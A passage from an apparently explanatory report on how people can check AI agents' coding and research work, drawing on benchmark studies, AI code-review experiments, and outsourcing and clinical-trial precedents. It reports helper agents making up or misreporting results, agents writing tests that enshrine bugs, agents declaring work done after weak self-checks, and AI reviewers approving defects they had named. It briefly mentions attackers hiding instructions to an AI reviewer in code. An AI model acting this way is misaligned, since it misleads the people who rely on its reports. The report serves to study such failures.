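| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
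| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| **Overall** | **2 out of 6 (reject)** | **1 out of 6 (strong reject)** |
| Grader's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

The agents did the programming well. They fixed problems with their computers, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce every result. Kirgis and colleagues read the code and logs and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. Helper agents made up or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught all five before the final draft.

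The faults were in the choice of data and the conclusions. The persona agent tested a few apparently hand-picked traits. The agent working on changes in data tried several signals, found that none worked well and concluded that no such signal could help, which the grader called "a huge leap". Both agents dropped promising ideas after experiments too small to rule them out, much as the researcher might wrongly dismiss a training variant after two runs. The dense, heavily qualified writing made these problems harder to see.

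AI reviewers noticed many of the same faults. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. But the serious objections came in long lists with minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. They added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again with better data. An AI review can therefore save a person some of the work of finding faults, but the person still has to decide which faults undermine the conclusion. Since both papers were poor, the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognized a good one.

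The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the study's leaders were also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. The researchers published the reviews so that others could judge them, and used GPT-5.6 Sol to repeat the experiment on changes in data. That agent found a better dataset but made many of the same mistakes.

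Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers because each review needed an expert on the question and took days. Conference reviewers spend much less time. NeurIPS, where the researchers had submitted their own papers, does not expect reviewers to verify every line. NeurIPS has twice asked two committees to judge the same papers independently, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions.

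## Checks that replace line-by-line reading

Carefully reading the 600-line evaluation script takes about three hours and would probably still miss many of its errors. The researcher can replace some of that reading with other checks, but each leaves some work for a person.

| Check | What it needs | What a good result establishes | What it leaves open | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
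| Automated tests | Inputs with known right answers | The code gives those answers | Every case without a test | Decide what the right answers are |
| Comparison with known values | A result the researcher already trusts | The code agrees with that result | Errors that would not change it | Choose the values and explain any mismatch |
| Independent re-implementation | The request and the data, but not the first script | Two versions agree | Misreadings that both versions share | Settle disagreements |
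| Formal proof | A precise statement and its proof | The conclusion follows from the assumptions | Whether the statement is the intended one | Read the statement and the assumptions |
| AI review | The change and the code around it | A model found nothing it considered serious | Errors that the model missed | Sort real problems from false alarms |
| Random sampling | Many similar items | A likely upper limit on the error rate | Which of the unchecked items are wrong | Check the sampled items carefully |

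### What passing tests establish

Code can pass its tests and still not be good enough to use. METR (2026), a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, studied how often this happens on SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench whose tasks people have checked. Four maintainers from the open-source projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, who decide which changes their projects accept, reviewed 296 changes by AI agents, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The agents ran on five models from 2024 and 2025.

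Maintainers don't always agree about what is acceptable, so METR also gave them 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already accepted. The maintainers did not know who had written which change. They accepted only 68% of the human changes. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%.

By this measure, the agents' success rate averaged 24 percentage points lower than their test pass rate, or 35 points lower without the adjustment. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted. Some only had poor style or ignored the project's standards, but others broke code elsewhere or did not fix the reported bug.

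The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while a human programmer can usually revise a change after review. METR therefore does not claim that agents are unable to write acceptable code. The models are also at least a year old, and newer ones may do better. But the projects' own developers wrote the tests for these particular bugs, and a researcher with a new script will rarely have tests that good.

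Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers often write a test for one specific change, so it may reject a different solution that works equally well. This seems to have been uncommon in METR's sample. The maintainers looked at changes the tests had rejected for 27 bug reports, and found a valid change for only one report.

### Tests that an agent writes for its own code

An agent whose script wrongly leaves out long questions may also write a test that expects 900 questions instead of 1,000, and the script will pass.

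*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) measured how often a model's tests expose a bug in the code it has just read, by failing on the faulty code and passing on the corrected version. When models saw the faulty code, only about 3% of their tests did this. They also wrote many more tests that required the wrong behavior when they saw the faulty code than when they saw the corrected code. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (2026) gives an example in which a model read code that compared two pieces of text incorrectly, assumed the error was intentional, and wrote a test that required it.

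One remedy is to write the tests from the request before any code exists. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) found that models' tests detected significantly fewer faults when written after faulty code than when written independently. But AI-written tests found at most about 30% of the faults in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs in large language models generated code?* (2026), even when the models had a description of the intended behavior and inputs that triggered the faults.

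Models can do much better when somebody already knows where the bug is. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) gave models relevant context about 29 real Python bugs, and the models' tests detected 69% of the bugs. The projects' existing tests, which people had written for general use rather than for these bugs, detected 17%. This is good evidence that AI can help stop an old bug from returning, but weaker evidence that it can find a new one.

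In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) found that agents also tended to declare a request complete once their own tests passed, though those tests barely lowered the chance of a missed error. They tested agents based on ten models on 280 series of 20 requests, with each series set in one part of a real project's history, and checked the work with hidden tests. On average, the agents finished 51% of the series with code that passed every hidden test. This rose to 59% when they received the message "verification failed" after each failed request and had one chance to repair the code.

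So a check from outside can help even if it contains almost no detail. The researcher could write five short questions with known answers, make one of them very long, and run the script on them. If the script counts only four questions, the omission is obvious. This takes a few minutes and resembles the acceptance tests firms use when they buy software. But somebody has to know that the script should count all five. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) also concludes that writing a correct specification still needs a person.

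### Known values and second versions

The researcher can check the new script by running it on a method whose result they already know. For example, if the existing method's 71.2% came from an older script that counted the long questions, the new script would give 73.6%, and the mismatch would be obvious.

Testing a fake model is also useful. One that picks among four options at random should score about 25%, and one that copies the answer key should score 100%. But the model that copies the key would still score 100% if the script left out 100 questions, so the researcher should choose fake models whose scores a likely error would change. None of these comparisons would reveal that the new model had trained on some of the test questions, because the fake models and the existing method did not train on them.

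*Independent re-implementation* means writing the program a second time without looking at the first version. The researcher could give the request and the question file to another agent, or write the few lines of scoring code by hand. Suppose the second version gives 66.6% instead of 74.0%. Comparing the two question by question would reveal the 100 long questions that only one version had counted. Unlike a test, re-implementation can expose a mistake that nobody thought to look for.

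Agreement between two versions is weaker evidence of correctness than it seems. If the request mentions "the test questions" and the project's notes wrongly describe `questions_b.jsonl` as the test file, the agents writing the two versions will probably both open it. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) notes that programs developed independently are known to fail in related ways. It recommends that each version start from the original claim and never from another version's code, because that would copy any misreading of the claim.

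Writing a second version of the scoring code takes much less time and compute than repeating the 40 training runs, so the researcher might reasonably repeat only the scoring and look for leaked questions separately.

### What formal proof settles

A *proof assistant* such as Lean is a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. It accepts a proof only if each step follows from the ones before, so nobody has to read the proof to know that the conclusion follows from the assumptions.

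In October 2026, OpenAI released 719 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results. According to Eigner and colleagues, human referees could not read that many in a reasonable time. About 42% of the main results had Lean versions. OpenAI warned that some of the others could have problems, so a person or another tool still has to check their arguments.

Even for the results with Lean versions, somebody has to check that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim. Suppose a manuscript claims something about every odd number, but the Lean version covers only prime numbers. Lean could accept a correct proof of that version, but the proof would not cover 9 or 15. Eigner and colleagues describe work by Bastounis and colleagues that found mismatches in a published Lean version of a claimed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move.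 One Lean estimate used *m* + 5 derivatives instead of *m* + 4.

Some mismatches come from Lean's conventions. In ordinary mathematics, no number is the greatest lower bound of an empty set of numbers, but Lean sets that bound to 0. A formula in Lean can therefore look meaningful even when it refers to something that does not exist.

Bastounis and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can always tell whether a translation keeps the meaning of the original. Eigner and colleagues suggest translating the formal statement literally back into ordinary language and comparing the result with the original. They also suggest changing one assumption at a time. If the proof still passes without an assumption that should matter, it never used that assumption. These steps make mismatches easier to find, but a person must still decide what an ambiguous claim was supposed to mean and whether the theorem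 is worth knowing.

Formal proof might reduce the reading in other sciences too. In *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (2026), Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov gave two agents four small problems, such as predicting when a cup of coffee would cool to 60°C. The agents proposed assumptions and wrote their reasoning in Lean, and a scientist reviewed the assumptions and conclusions. Both agents solved all four problems. The scientist had to read only 292 of the 2,277 lines in the eight proofs, about an eighth.

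That understates the work a little, because the scientist often had to review several versions, as many as six for the problem about fish in a lake. Most research is also harder to express as a proof than these problems were. For the evaluation script, a proof could establish that `evaluate` returns the percentage of loaded questions that the model answered correctly, but not that `questions_b.jsonl` was the right file to load.

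### AI reviewers

Having another AI read the code is the easiest substitute to arrange, and it doesn't require a precise statement of what the code should do. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 2.83 million pull requests by agents and found that at least 8.8% had received an AI review. Duma and colleagues studied a smaller set of projects and found that AI tools were the only visible reviewers for 58% of the reviewed agent pull requests.

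*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent test of what these reviewers catch. It uses 1,000 changes from 98 open-source projects, each with a bug that people had confirmed and fixed. Human reviewers had found half of these bugs before the project accepted the change, and the rest were found only later.

The best AI reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, identified the known bug in its top five comments for 71.9% of the changes. A review took about ten minutes and cost roughly $3. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, scored 47.7%. The reviewers did worse on long changes and on bugs that were not visible in the changed lines alone. In two large private codebases, where such bugs were more common, performance was up to 25.5% lower.

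Cuadron and Gupta asked ten models to accept or reject 2,180 finished implementations, half of them wrong. The models were right only 53% of the time. Seven models accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong implementations. The other three were stricter, but rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct ones.

These results are compatible, because Yang and colleagues counted whether a reviewer mentioned the bug and did not penalize false alarms. In the other experiment, an agent had also already considered the wrong implementations finished, so their errors may have been unusually hard to notice. AI reviewers therefore seem better at suggesting what to look at than at deciding whether to accept the work.

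An AI reviewer can approve a change after describing what is wrong with it. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), a version of Claude Haiku accepted 28 wrong changes in one setting, and it had named the defect in 16 of those reviews. The researcher should therefore read the comments even if the AI approves the script.

Developers spend time reading many suggestions from AI reviewers that they don't adopt. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, counted the specific code edits that reviewers suggested in 300 open-source projects. Developers adopted 16.6% of 88,011 suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of 25,673 from people. That is about 14,500 adopted suggestions from each group, but developers had more than three times as many AI suggestions to consider. This may be one reason why, in Newman and colleagues' survey, reviewers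 who used AI found it no easier to keep up.

Zhong and colleagues examined 383 suggestions that developers had not adopted and found that only 29% were incorrect. In another 24%, the developer had fixed the problem in a different way. The data end in November 2025, so they don't cover the newest reviewers.

AI reviewers can be especially useful for material that nobody would otherwise read. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. Several were impressed that the AI had opened the analysis code, and one thought a human reviewer would not have.

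### Checkers that miss the same errors

Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, the second will miss 20% of the errors that got past the first, so together they miss 0.20 × 0.20 = 4%. If they always miss the same errors, they still miss 20% together, and the second check finds no additional errors.

Most pairs are presumably somewhere in between. If each checker misses a share *m* of errors, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, then:

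**share that both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)**

With *m* at 20% and *r* at 0.5, both miss 12% of errors, three times as many as if they were independent.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models' errors were correlated, especially among accurate models and those from the same developer. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one set of questions. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that when models judged which of two answers was better, those from different companies were about as correlated as those from the same company. A model from another company may therefore help less than the researcher expects.

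Song tested this on 30 pieces of AI-generated code and text with 150 planted errors. Two fresh reviews by the model that had produced the material found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by a model from another company found 56.7%. But two reviews by the other company's model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so that model may just have been a better reviewer. Song worked alone and excluded some sessions with doubtful records, so this is weak evidence about how much variety helps.

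People and AI also seem to share some blind spots. The best AI reviewer in the experiment by Yang and colleagues found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught, but only 64.2% of those they had missed. That still made it a useful second check.

A different source of information often helps more than another reviewer. Ten AI reviewers who see only the evaluation script could all miss that it tests the model on the wrong file, while one who also sees the original request might notice.

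### Checking a random sample

If an agent produces hundreds of similar items, a person can check some of them and estimate how many of the rest are wrong. Suppose 5% of the items contain an error. The chance that 59 randomly chosen items are all correct is:

**0.95^59 = 0.048, or 4.8%**

If a person checks 59 random items and finds no errors, they can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. Showing that the rate is even lower requires a much larger sample.

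| Items checked, all correct | Error rate supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 59 | Below 5% |
| 299 | Below 1% |
| 2,995 | Below 0.1% |

Sampling works well when each item is easy to check. For example, the researcher could look up the right answers to 59 of the 900 questions and compare them with the answer key. Sampling 59 scripts would be much less practical, because reading them at three hours each would take 177 hours.

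The calculation also assumes that the person finds every error in the sample. If they catch only half, as reviewers often do, 59 scripts that appear correct are only evidence that the error rate is below 10%.

Random sampling protects poorly against rare, severe errors. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 changes to a program, and one of them deletes users' data. A random sample of 59 changes has only a 5.9% chance of including that one. If the sample misses it, a reviewer may find nothing wrong and correctly conclude that the error rate is below 5%. An error rate also counts the deletion and a misspelled message equally, although the deletion is far more harmful. A safer plan is to check every change that can delete data and sample the rest.

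### Whether people must read every change

People who use agents disagree about how much of the code a person should read. The best reason for reading every change is that agents often don't notice their mistakes, and neither tests nor AI reviewers reliably catch them. These mistakes also lead to more mistakes. Cuadron and Gupta found that an agent was about twice as likely to fail a request when it was building on code with an unnoticed error. A person who knows what the code is meant to do can catch the error before the agent builds on it. But requiring a person to approve every change doesn't ensure that they read it carefully, and careful reviewers still miss many bugs.

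*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents should replace human inspection altogether. The best argument for this is that reading is slow, people get tired, and AI reviewers have been improving quickly. People could spend the time saved deciding what the software should do and how to test it. The paper proposes requiring several independent agents to agree before a team accepts a change. It acknowledges that an AI reviewer may approve code when it is unsure, that similar models may overlook the same problem, and that an attacker could hide instructions to the reviewer in the code. Requiring agreement would help little if the agents all missed the same problem.

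Others would have people read some changes closely and leave the rest mostly to automated checks. Yang and colleagues recommend giving complex changes more human and automated review. People then review the changes that AI reviewers handle worst, and have more time for each one. But it is hard to tell which changes are risky without reading them. Size is an incomplete guide, since the most dangerous change to the evaluation script might be to the single line that names the question file. The human-written fixes in METR's sample changed only about 17 lines on average, yet agents' attempts at the same tasks often passed the tests and still fell short.

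Reviewing code according to risk seems the most sensible of these policies for now. The best AI reviewer missed more than a quarter of the known bugs, too many for it to be the only reviewer of important code, but it found enough to be worth using on all code. Teams should judge a change's risk by what would happen if it were wrong, as well as by its length. None of these studies compared the three policies in similar teams and counted the errors that reached users, so nobody yet knows how many more errors a team would miss by reading less.

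## Outsourced software and contracted research as precedents

Long before AI agents existed, many companies paid outside suppliers to write code and had to decide how closely to check it. A bank that orders a payment system is in much the same position as the researcher with the 600-line evaluation script. Its staff know roughly what they want, but they did not watch the work and will have to deal with any mistake they miss. Drug companies have a similar problem with data, since hospitals record most of a clinical trial's results and the company has to decide whether to rely on them.

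### How buyers checked what suppliers delivered

Buyers of software have usually combined several of the methods in this table.

| Method | How it works | Main cost to the buyer | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed specification | The buyer writes down what the software must do before the supplier starts | Time from the people who know the business best | Misunderstandings, before anyone has written code |
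| Staged delivery | The supplier hands over partial results | Repeated reviews | Work that is heading in the wrong direction |
| Acceptance test | The buyer runs the finished software on agreed cases before accepting it | Choosing the cases and working out the right answers | Wrong results in the cases tested |
| Supplier certification | An assessor rates how the supplier organizes its work | Little directly, though certified suppliers may charge more | Badly organized suppliers, before the buyer signs a contract |
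| Liaison staff | People from one side work at the other side's office | Salaries and travel | Misunderstandings about things nobody wrote down |
| Independent verification | A team separate from the developers examines their work | A second group of specialists | Errors that the developers' own assumptions hide from them |

The best-known certification was the Capability Maturity Model (CMM), from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. It rated organizations from level 1, where success depends on individual effort, to level 5, where the organization measures its own methods and keeps improving them. The rating describes how a supplier usually works, so even a level 5 supplier can misunderstand a particular job.

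NASA uses independent verification for some of its most critical software. Reviewers from a separate organization check requirements and designs as well as finished code, so they can point out a mistake before the developers build on it. Few buyers could afford a second team for everything, so independent verification makes most sense where a failure would be very expensive.

Specifications take less effort, but nobody can foresee everything that should go into one. Herbsleb and Grinter studied a software project whose teams worked at several sites and relied on plans, written procedures and descriptions of how the parts would connect. Putting the parts together was still the hardest stage. People at different sites rarely talked informally, and they had made conflicting assumptions without realizing it.

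### What the buyer's own work cost

A supplier's price does not include the time that the buyer's staff spend explaining the job and checking the result. Dibbern, Winkler and Heinzl (2008), in *Explaining Variations in Client Extra Costs between Software Projects Offshored to India*, looked for these *extra costs* in six projects at a large German financial company. They carried out 27 interviews with the company's staff and its Indian suppliers, and sorted the extra work into four kinds:

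- **specification and design**, which meant defining what the software should do and sometimes how to build it;
- **knowledge transfer**, or teaching the supplier's staff about the company's business and existing systems;
- **control**, the work of making sure that the supplier delivered what the company wanted, including the search for errors;
- **coordination**, or fitting together the work of the two sides.

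The company had not recorded how many hours its staff spent on any of this. One project manager said nobody had revisited the original cost calculation. The researchers therefore rated the extra costs from what people said in the interviews.

| Project | Knowledge needed of this company's business and systems | Extra costs | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild part of the current-account system | High | High | Below expectations |
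| Build a billing system for corporate payments | High | High | Below expectations |
| Maintain an old payment platform | Medium to high | Medium to high | Below expectations |
| Maintain a subsidiary's payment software | Medium to high | Medium to high | Below in-house work |
| Maintain software for corporate customers' electronic payments | Medium | Low | No complaint |
| Build a web portal | Low to medium | Low to medium | Below expectations |

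Extra costs were highest where the supplier needed knowledge that only the buyer could teach. The current-account system was more than 25 years old and contained business rules that the company's business unit had forgotten. The company had expected the supplier to do 60% of the work on it, but according to one manager its own staff did 70%. On the billing system, the project manager needed three more people to coordinate the work and thought this could easily add €600,000 to the cost.

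Writing more down helped only partly. For the old payment platform, the company hired four consultants to write detailed specifications. The company's staff still complained of having to explain the same things repeatedly, and the project manager estimated that only about 60% of the necessary knowledge was on paper. The electronic payments project was much cheaper to manage, probably in part because the supplier's project leader and one of his colleagues had worked on the company's systems before.

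Dibbern and colleagues found that most of the supplier's programmers were trying hard but misunderstood what the company needed, and the company's staff spent far more time than planned looking for the resulting errors. On the current-account project, the staff even built their own technical version to check whether the supplier's was right, which used up some of the time that outsourcing was supposed to save. Economists often explain the cost of supervising suppliers by *opportunism*: a supplier that knows more than the buyer can cut corners, so the buyer has to keep watch. The study found only a little evidence of this, mainly in the way suppliers staffed the projects with beginners or moved people elsewhere.

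Certification did not remove the need for supervision either. The manager of the web portal project found it "unbelievable" that he had to keep track of the plan himself even though the supplier had the highest CMM rating. His complaint alone doesn't show that certified suppliers were no better than others.

The study also covers only one company, whose managers helped choose projects with both high and low extra costs, so the six projects are not evidence of how common high costs are. Dibbern and colleagues cite earlier research in which about half of offshore projects saved nothing or cost more than before, while successful ones saved 20% to 50%. They did not compare the six projects with similar in-house work, which would also have needed some explaining and checking.

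### Controlling the result or the way of working

Management researchers distinguish two ways of supervising someone else's work. With *outcome control*, the buyer judges what the supplier delivers. With *process control*, which they usually call behavior control, the buyer also sets or watches how the supplier works. Laurie Kirsch applied this distinction to companies' internal software projects in the 1990s.

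Suppose a bank orders a program that calculates customers' fees. It could control the outcome by running the program on 500 old accounts and refusing to pay unless every fee is right. It could control the process by requiring a second programmer to review each change, or by holding a weekly meeting about the design. Checking the 500 accounts requires almost no knowledge of programming, but to control the process, the bank needs people who understand software well enough to know which ways of working lead to good results.

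*Portfolios of Control in Outsourced Software Development Projects* (Choudhury and Sabherwal, 2003) followed five outsourced projects and found that buyers relied mostly on outcome control, especially at the start. They often added process control later, along with measures to help suppliers supervise themselves. In general, buyers started with simple controls and needed many more after the supplier's performance had disappointed them. Only two projects used shared values (*clan control*), which required common goals or frequent contact between buyer and supplier.

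The German company's projects suggest that results alone were not enough because a bad result comes late, after the supplier has worked on it for months, and does not show which misunderstanding caused it. On the billing system, the company had left the analysis to the supplier. When its staff inspected the functional specifications at the end of a phase, they found many gaps, and the company took back every task except the programming. On the subsidiary's software, the supplier worked for a long time on a document that turned out to be completely different from what was wanted. The team then asked to see partial results earlier.

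The managers of the current-account project assumed that the supplier's staff had understood their explanations because nobody asked questions. They discovered the misunderstandings only when they asked the staff to present what they had learned, and they made this a regular step. Managers blamed Indian working culture for the lack of questions, though a supplier's representative on the billing project said that culture was never a problem. All six projects paired German buyers with Indian suppliers, so the study can't separate the effect of culture from the effect of being new to a complicated system.

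None of this proves that process control improves software. Buyers tended to add it to projects that were already in trouble, so a simple comparison would make it look harmful. A fair test would have to assign it to some projects and not others from the start. *Boundary spanning*, or regular contact between the two companies, might make either kind of control easier. *The Role of Organizational Controls and Boundary Spanning in Software Development Outsourcing* proposes that it does so by letting knowledge pass between buyer and supplier.

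### Distance made work slower

Outsourcing often combines a change of company with a change of place. Studies of large companies with several offices help to separate the two.

*An Empirical Study of Speed and Communication in Globally Distributed Software Development* (Herbsleb and Mockus, 2003) examined two years of software changes in two departments of Lucent, a telephone equipment maker. Each change began with a request to fix a problem or add a feature, and the study measured the time from the first edit to the last.

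| | Everyone at one site | People at two or more sites |
|---|---|---|
| Department A (2,227 changes) | 5 days | 12.7 days |
| Department B (4,974 changes) | 7 days | 18 days |

Changes that involved several sites took about two and a half times as long as single-site changes in both departments. After Herbsleb and Mockus controlled for the number of people involved, the size of the change and the number of modules it touched, distance made no clear difference. The most likely explanation is that work across sites involves more people, and each additional person takes time to find and consult. But the analysis is correlational, so it does not prove what caused the delay.

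A survey of 92 people in Department A fits this account. They waited for information or a decision from another site about as often as from their own, roughly twice a month. But waits for another site averaged 2.4 days, compared with 0.9 days for their own. In a typical week they dealt with 16 people at their own site and five elsewhere, and had more trouble working out whom to ask at other sites.

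Slower work is not necessarily worse. *Does Distributed Development Affect Software Quality?* (Bird, Nagappan and colleagues, 2009) compared the number of failures in more than 3,000 components of Microsoft's Windows Vista operating system in the six months after release. A component counted as distributed if at least a quarter of the changes to it came from outside its owner's location. Distributed components had 9.2% more failures, but adjusting for the number of developers reduced the difference to 4.6%, which could be due to chance. The distributed components were about as large and complex as the others, so managers had apparently not kept the difficult ones at a single location.

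Bird and colleagues think Microsoft's practices prevented most of the harm. Experienced engineers moved from the main office near Seattle to Hyderabad early in the project. Most of them were originally from India, so they could explain each office to the other. All the sites used the same tools, followed the same schedule and combined their code in small steps. Each component had one engineer who was clearly responsible for it and who made about half of its changes on average. The researchers also describe a Motorola project whose team ranked liaison staff as the most important reason for its success with several sites.

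The study did not test these explanations, which come from conversations with Microsoft's managers and developers. It also included no outsourced code. Bird and colleagues say they have no reason to expect the same result for an outsourced project, where the two sides may have different tools and aims and less reason to help each other. Together with an earlier study of Vista, their results suggest that divisions within an organization predict failures much better than distance does.

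### Clinical trials and the value of checking everything

Research has a similar problem. The *sponsor* of a clinical trial, often a drug company, pays doctors at many hospitals to treat patients and report what happens. Hospital staff copy information from medical records into the trial's forms. In *source data verification*, the sponsor sends someone to compare the forms with the original records. For decades, many sponsors checked nearly every value this way, although international guidelines did not require it.

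*Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research* (Hamidi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2024) reports estimates that verification accounts for 25% to 40% of the cost of a trial. *Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials* (Sheetz, Wilson and colleagues, 2014) gives a figure of up to 25% for hospital visits made mainly for verification.

Sheetz and colleagues analysed 1,168 completed trials from 53 sponsors to find out what this spending achieved. Hospitals or sponsors later corrected only 3.7% of the data by any method, and verification accounted for about a third of those corrections. In the median trial, verification changed 1.1% of the data.

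Whether that justifies the effort depends on which values were wrong, but the researchers could not separate critical data, such as whether a patient had died, from minor details, such as the date of a visit. They worked for drug companies and for Medidata, which sells software for running trials, so their employers stood to gain from a move away from full verification. They also counted only the errors that verification corrected, not those it missed.

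*The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial* (Tudur Smith, Stocken and colleagues, 2012) provides a more direct test by comparing analyses of the same trial with and without the corrections. According to Sheetz and colleagues' summary, most errors were random copying mistakes that affected the treatment groups about equally. Correcting them altered one secondary analysis but none of the main conclusions. Even after verifying everything, the team had not detected four patients who should not have been in the trial.

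Regulators came to favor *risk-based monitoring*, in which sponsors concentrate on the data and procedures that matter most to patients' safety and the trial's conclusions. Sponsors can do some of this monitoring centrally, for example by looking for hospitals with unusual patterns in their results. According to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Analysis finds 100% SDV has minimal impact on overall data quality* (2014), the US Food and Drug Administration said in 2013 that this approach was more likely to protect patients than routine visits and full verification. The European Medicines Agency has also criticized monitoring that is disproportionate to the risk, but according to Hamidi and colleagues, it wants evidence that the alternatives are no worse.

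Sponsors were slow to adopt reduced verification. Only about 20% had done so before the COVID-19 pandemic, by one estimate that Hamidi and colleagues cite. Even after the pandemic had forced researchers to do without hospital visits, some funders still wanted traditional checks. *Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification* (2025) describes a trial of COVID-19 treatments that ran from July 2020 to May 2022 with no verification at the hospitals. A US government funder then asked for extensive verification, and monitors spent the next seven months doing it in person.

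Partial verification can save a fairly modest amount of time. In *Evaluation of Data Errors and Monitoring Activities in a Trial in Japan* (2021), monitors spent 12.0 hours per patient at hospitals where they checked everything and 9.7 hours at hospitals that switched to partial checks. The number of corrections per patient was similar, at 24.3 and 21.8.

Nobody seems to have measured how accurate verification is, which is the main gap in this evidence. Hamidi and colleagues reviewed 28 articles on its quality and found only comparisons of one method with another. They argue that sponsors assumed for years that values were correct because every value had been checked, although people who compare two records by eye miss many differences. They oppose reducing verification without knowing how many serious errors would then go undetected. Slightly more is known about code review, because experiments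 with planted bugs give at least a rough idea of what reviewers miss.

### Why a wrong value differs from a wrong line

The 1.1% does not show that a researcher can safely skip most of an agent's script. Sponsors could relax their checks partly because copying errors are usually random, and *Statistical Considerations for Trials in Adjuvant Treatment of Colorectal Cancer* (2020) notes that random errors play almost no part in biasing the results of large randomized trials.

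The same is true of random errors in the invented experiment. Suppose that 1% of the marks flip at random, from right to wrong or from wrong to right. On average, the new method's score would fall from 74.0% to 73.5% and the old method's from 71.2% to 70.8%, so the gain would shrink only from 2.8 percentage points to 2.7.

A wrong file name is a single error too, but it affects every question, as does a line that drops the long questions from only one method's test. Code repeats its mistakes, so it is more like a hospital that has misunderstood the instructions than a clerk who sometimes mistypes a number. Sponsors look for that kind of error by examining procedures and patterns across the whole dataset. The researcher can likewise check which files the script opens and how many questions it counts, and reserve random sampling for things like the answer key.

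### How far an agent resembles a supplier

A software supplier has a reason to test its work before delivery, because if the work is bad, the supplier may go unpaid, have to repair it at its own expense or lose the next contract. By contrast, one researcher's wrong result will hardly affect an AI company's reputation, and the company's terms of service are unlikely to promise that a particular script is correct, so the researcher bears almost all the consequences of an error.

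This difference may matter less than it seems. The German company had contracts with established suppliers, and most of its projects still disappointed, mainly because the suppliers' staff lacked knowledge that existed only inside the company. Similarly, an agent that doesn't know about `questions_c` will not use it, however well it programs. The precedent suggests that **the amount of checking should depend on how much private knowledge a task needs**, as well as on how hard it is. An analysis that depends on which questions somebody set aside last spring would then need more checking than an update to a standard software library, even if the analysis code is simple.

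Agents also differ from suppliers in what they remember. A supplier's staff learn about a client over the years, and the German company lost that benefit whenever they left. An agent often starts a new task with no memory of the last one. But it can read fifty pages of notes in moments, as often as necessary, so nobody has to keep repeating an explanation. Notes about what each file contains and why the project makes certain choices are therefore more useful with an agent than they were with a supplier. They don't help with what nobody thought to write down, which on the old payment platform was about 40% of what the supplier needed to know.

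Agents also work much faster than suppliers. A buyer might see partial results from a supplier once a month, but the researcher can ask for a plan, read it, and have the data-loading code a few minutes later. Before writing the plan, the agent could restate the request and list what it thinks each file contains, much as the German managers asked their suppliers to present what they had learned. If the list describes `questions_b` as a fresh test set, the researcher can correct it before the agent runs anything. The researcher still has to check the result, because an agent may describe the task correctly and then do something else.

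An AI agent's speed removes only about half of the waiting that slowed Lucent's developers, because the agent answers at once but then waits for the person. Staged delivery interrupts the researcher at each stage, so it makes sense to put the stages where a misunderstanding would waste a lot of time or computing, such as just before the 40 training runs.

AI-generated work is also easy to redo. A buyer who rejects a supplier's software may face months of argument about who should pay, whereas a researcher can ask the AI to try again. This makes it easier to reject doubtful work, but somebody has to check the new version, including the parts that were right before. Researchers may also be tempted to keep asking until the number looks good, which is another way of picking the highest of many noisy scores.

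Agents probably change process control more than any other method. Buyers put it off because it took skilled staff, meetings and flights to India. An agent's logs can record every command it ran, and the researcher can search them for every file the agent opened. Such records greatly helped the language model that looked for faults in Luo and colleagues' experiment. Some process control requires no reading. If the researcher keeps `questions_c` on a different computer, the agent cannot use it to choose between variants.

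So the researcher doesn't have to wait for disappointing results, as buyers often did, before looking at how an agent works. Certification deserves more caution, because a high score on a programming benchmark, like a high CMM rating, is a much stronger reason to choose a supplier than to accept a particular delivery.

Agents also make it easier to measure what checking misses, which the sponsors of clinical trials apparently never measured. The researcher could have an agent plant one known mistake in each of ten old scripts, mix them with ten sound ones, and see how many of the mistakes the usual checks find. Planted mistakes may be easier to spot than real ones, so the test would probably overstate how well the checks work. Still, if the checks found only four of the ten, the researcher would know not to rely on them for an important result.

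## When delegating and checking takes less time than doing the work

One of the German project managers said that nobody had gone back to the original calculation to see whether outsourcing had been worthwhile. A researcher can do a rough version of that calculation for a single evaluation script before deciding whether to use an agent.

### The break-even condition

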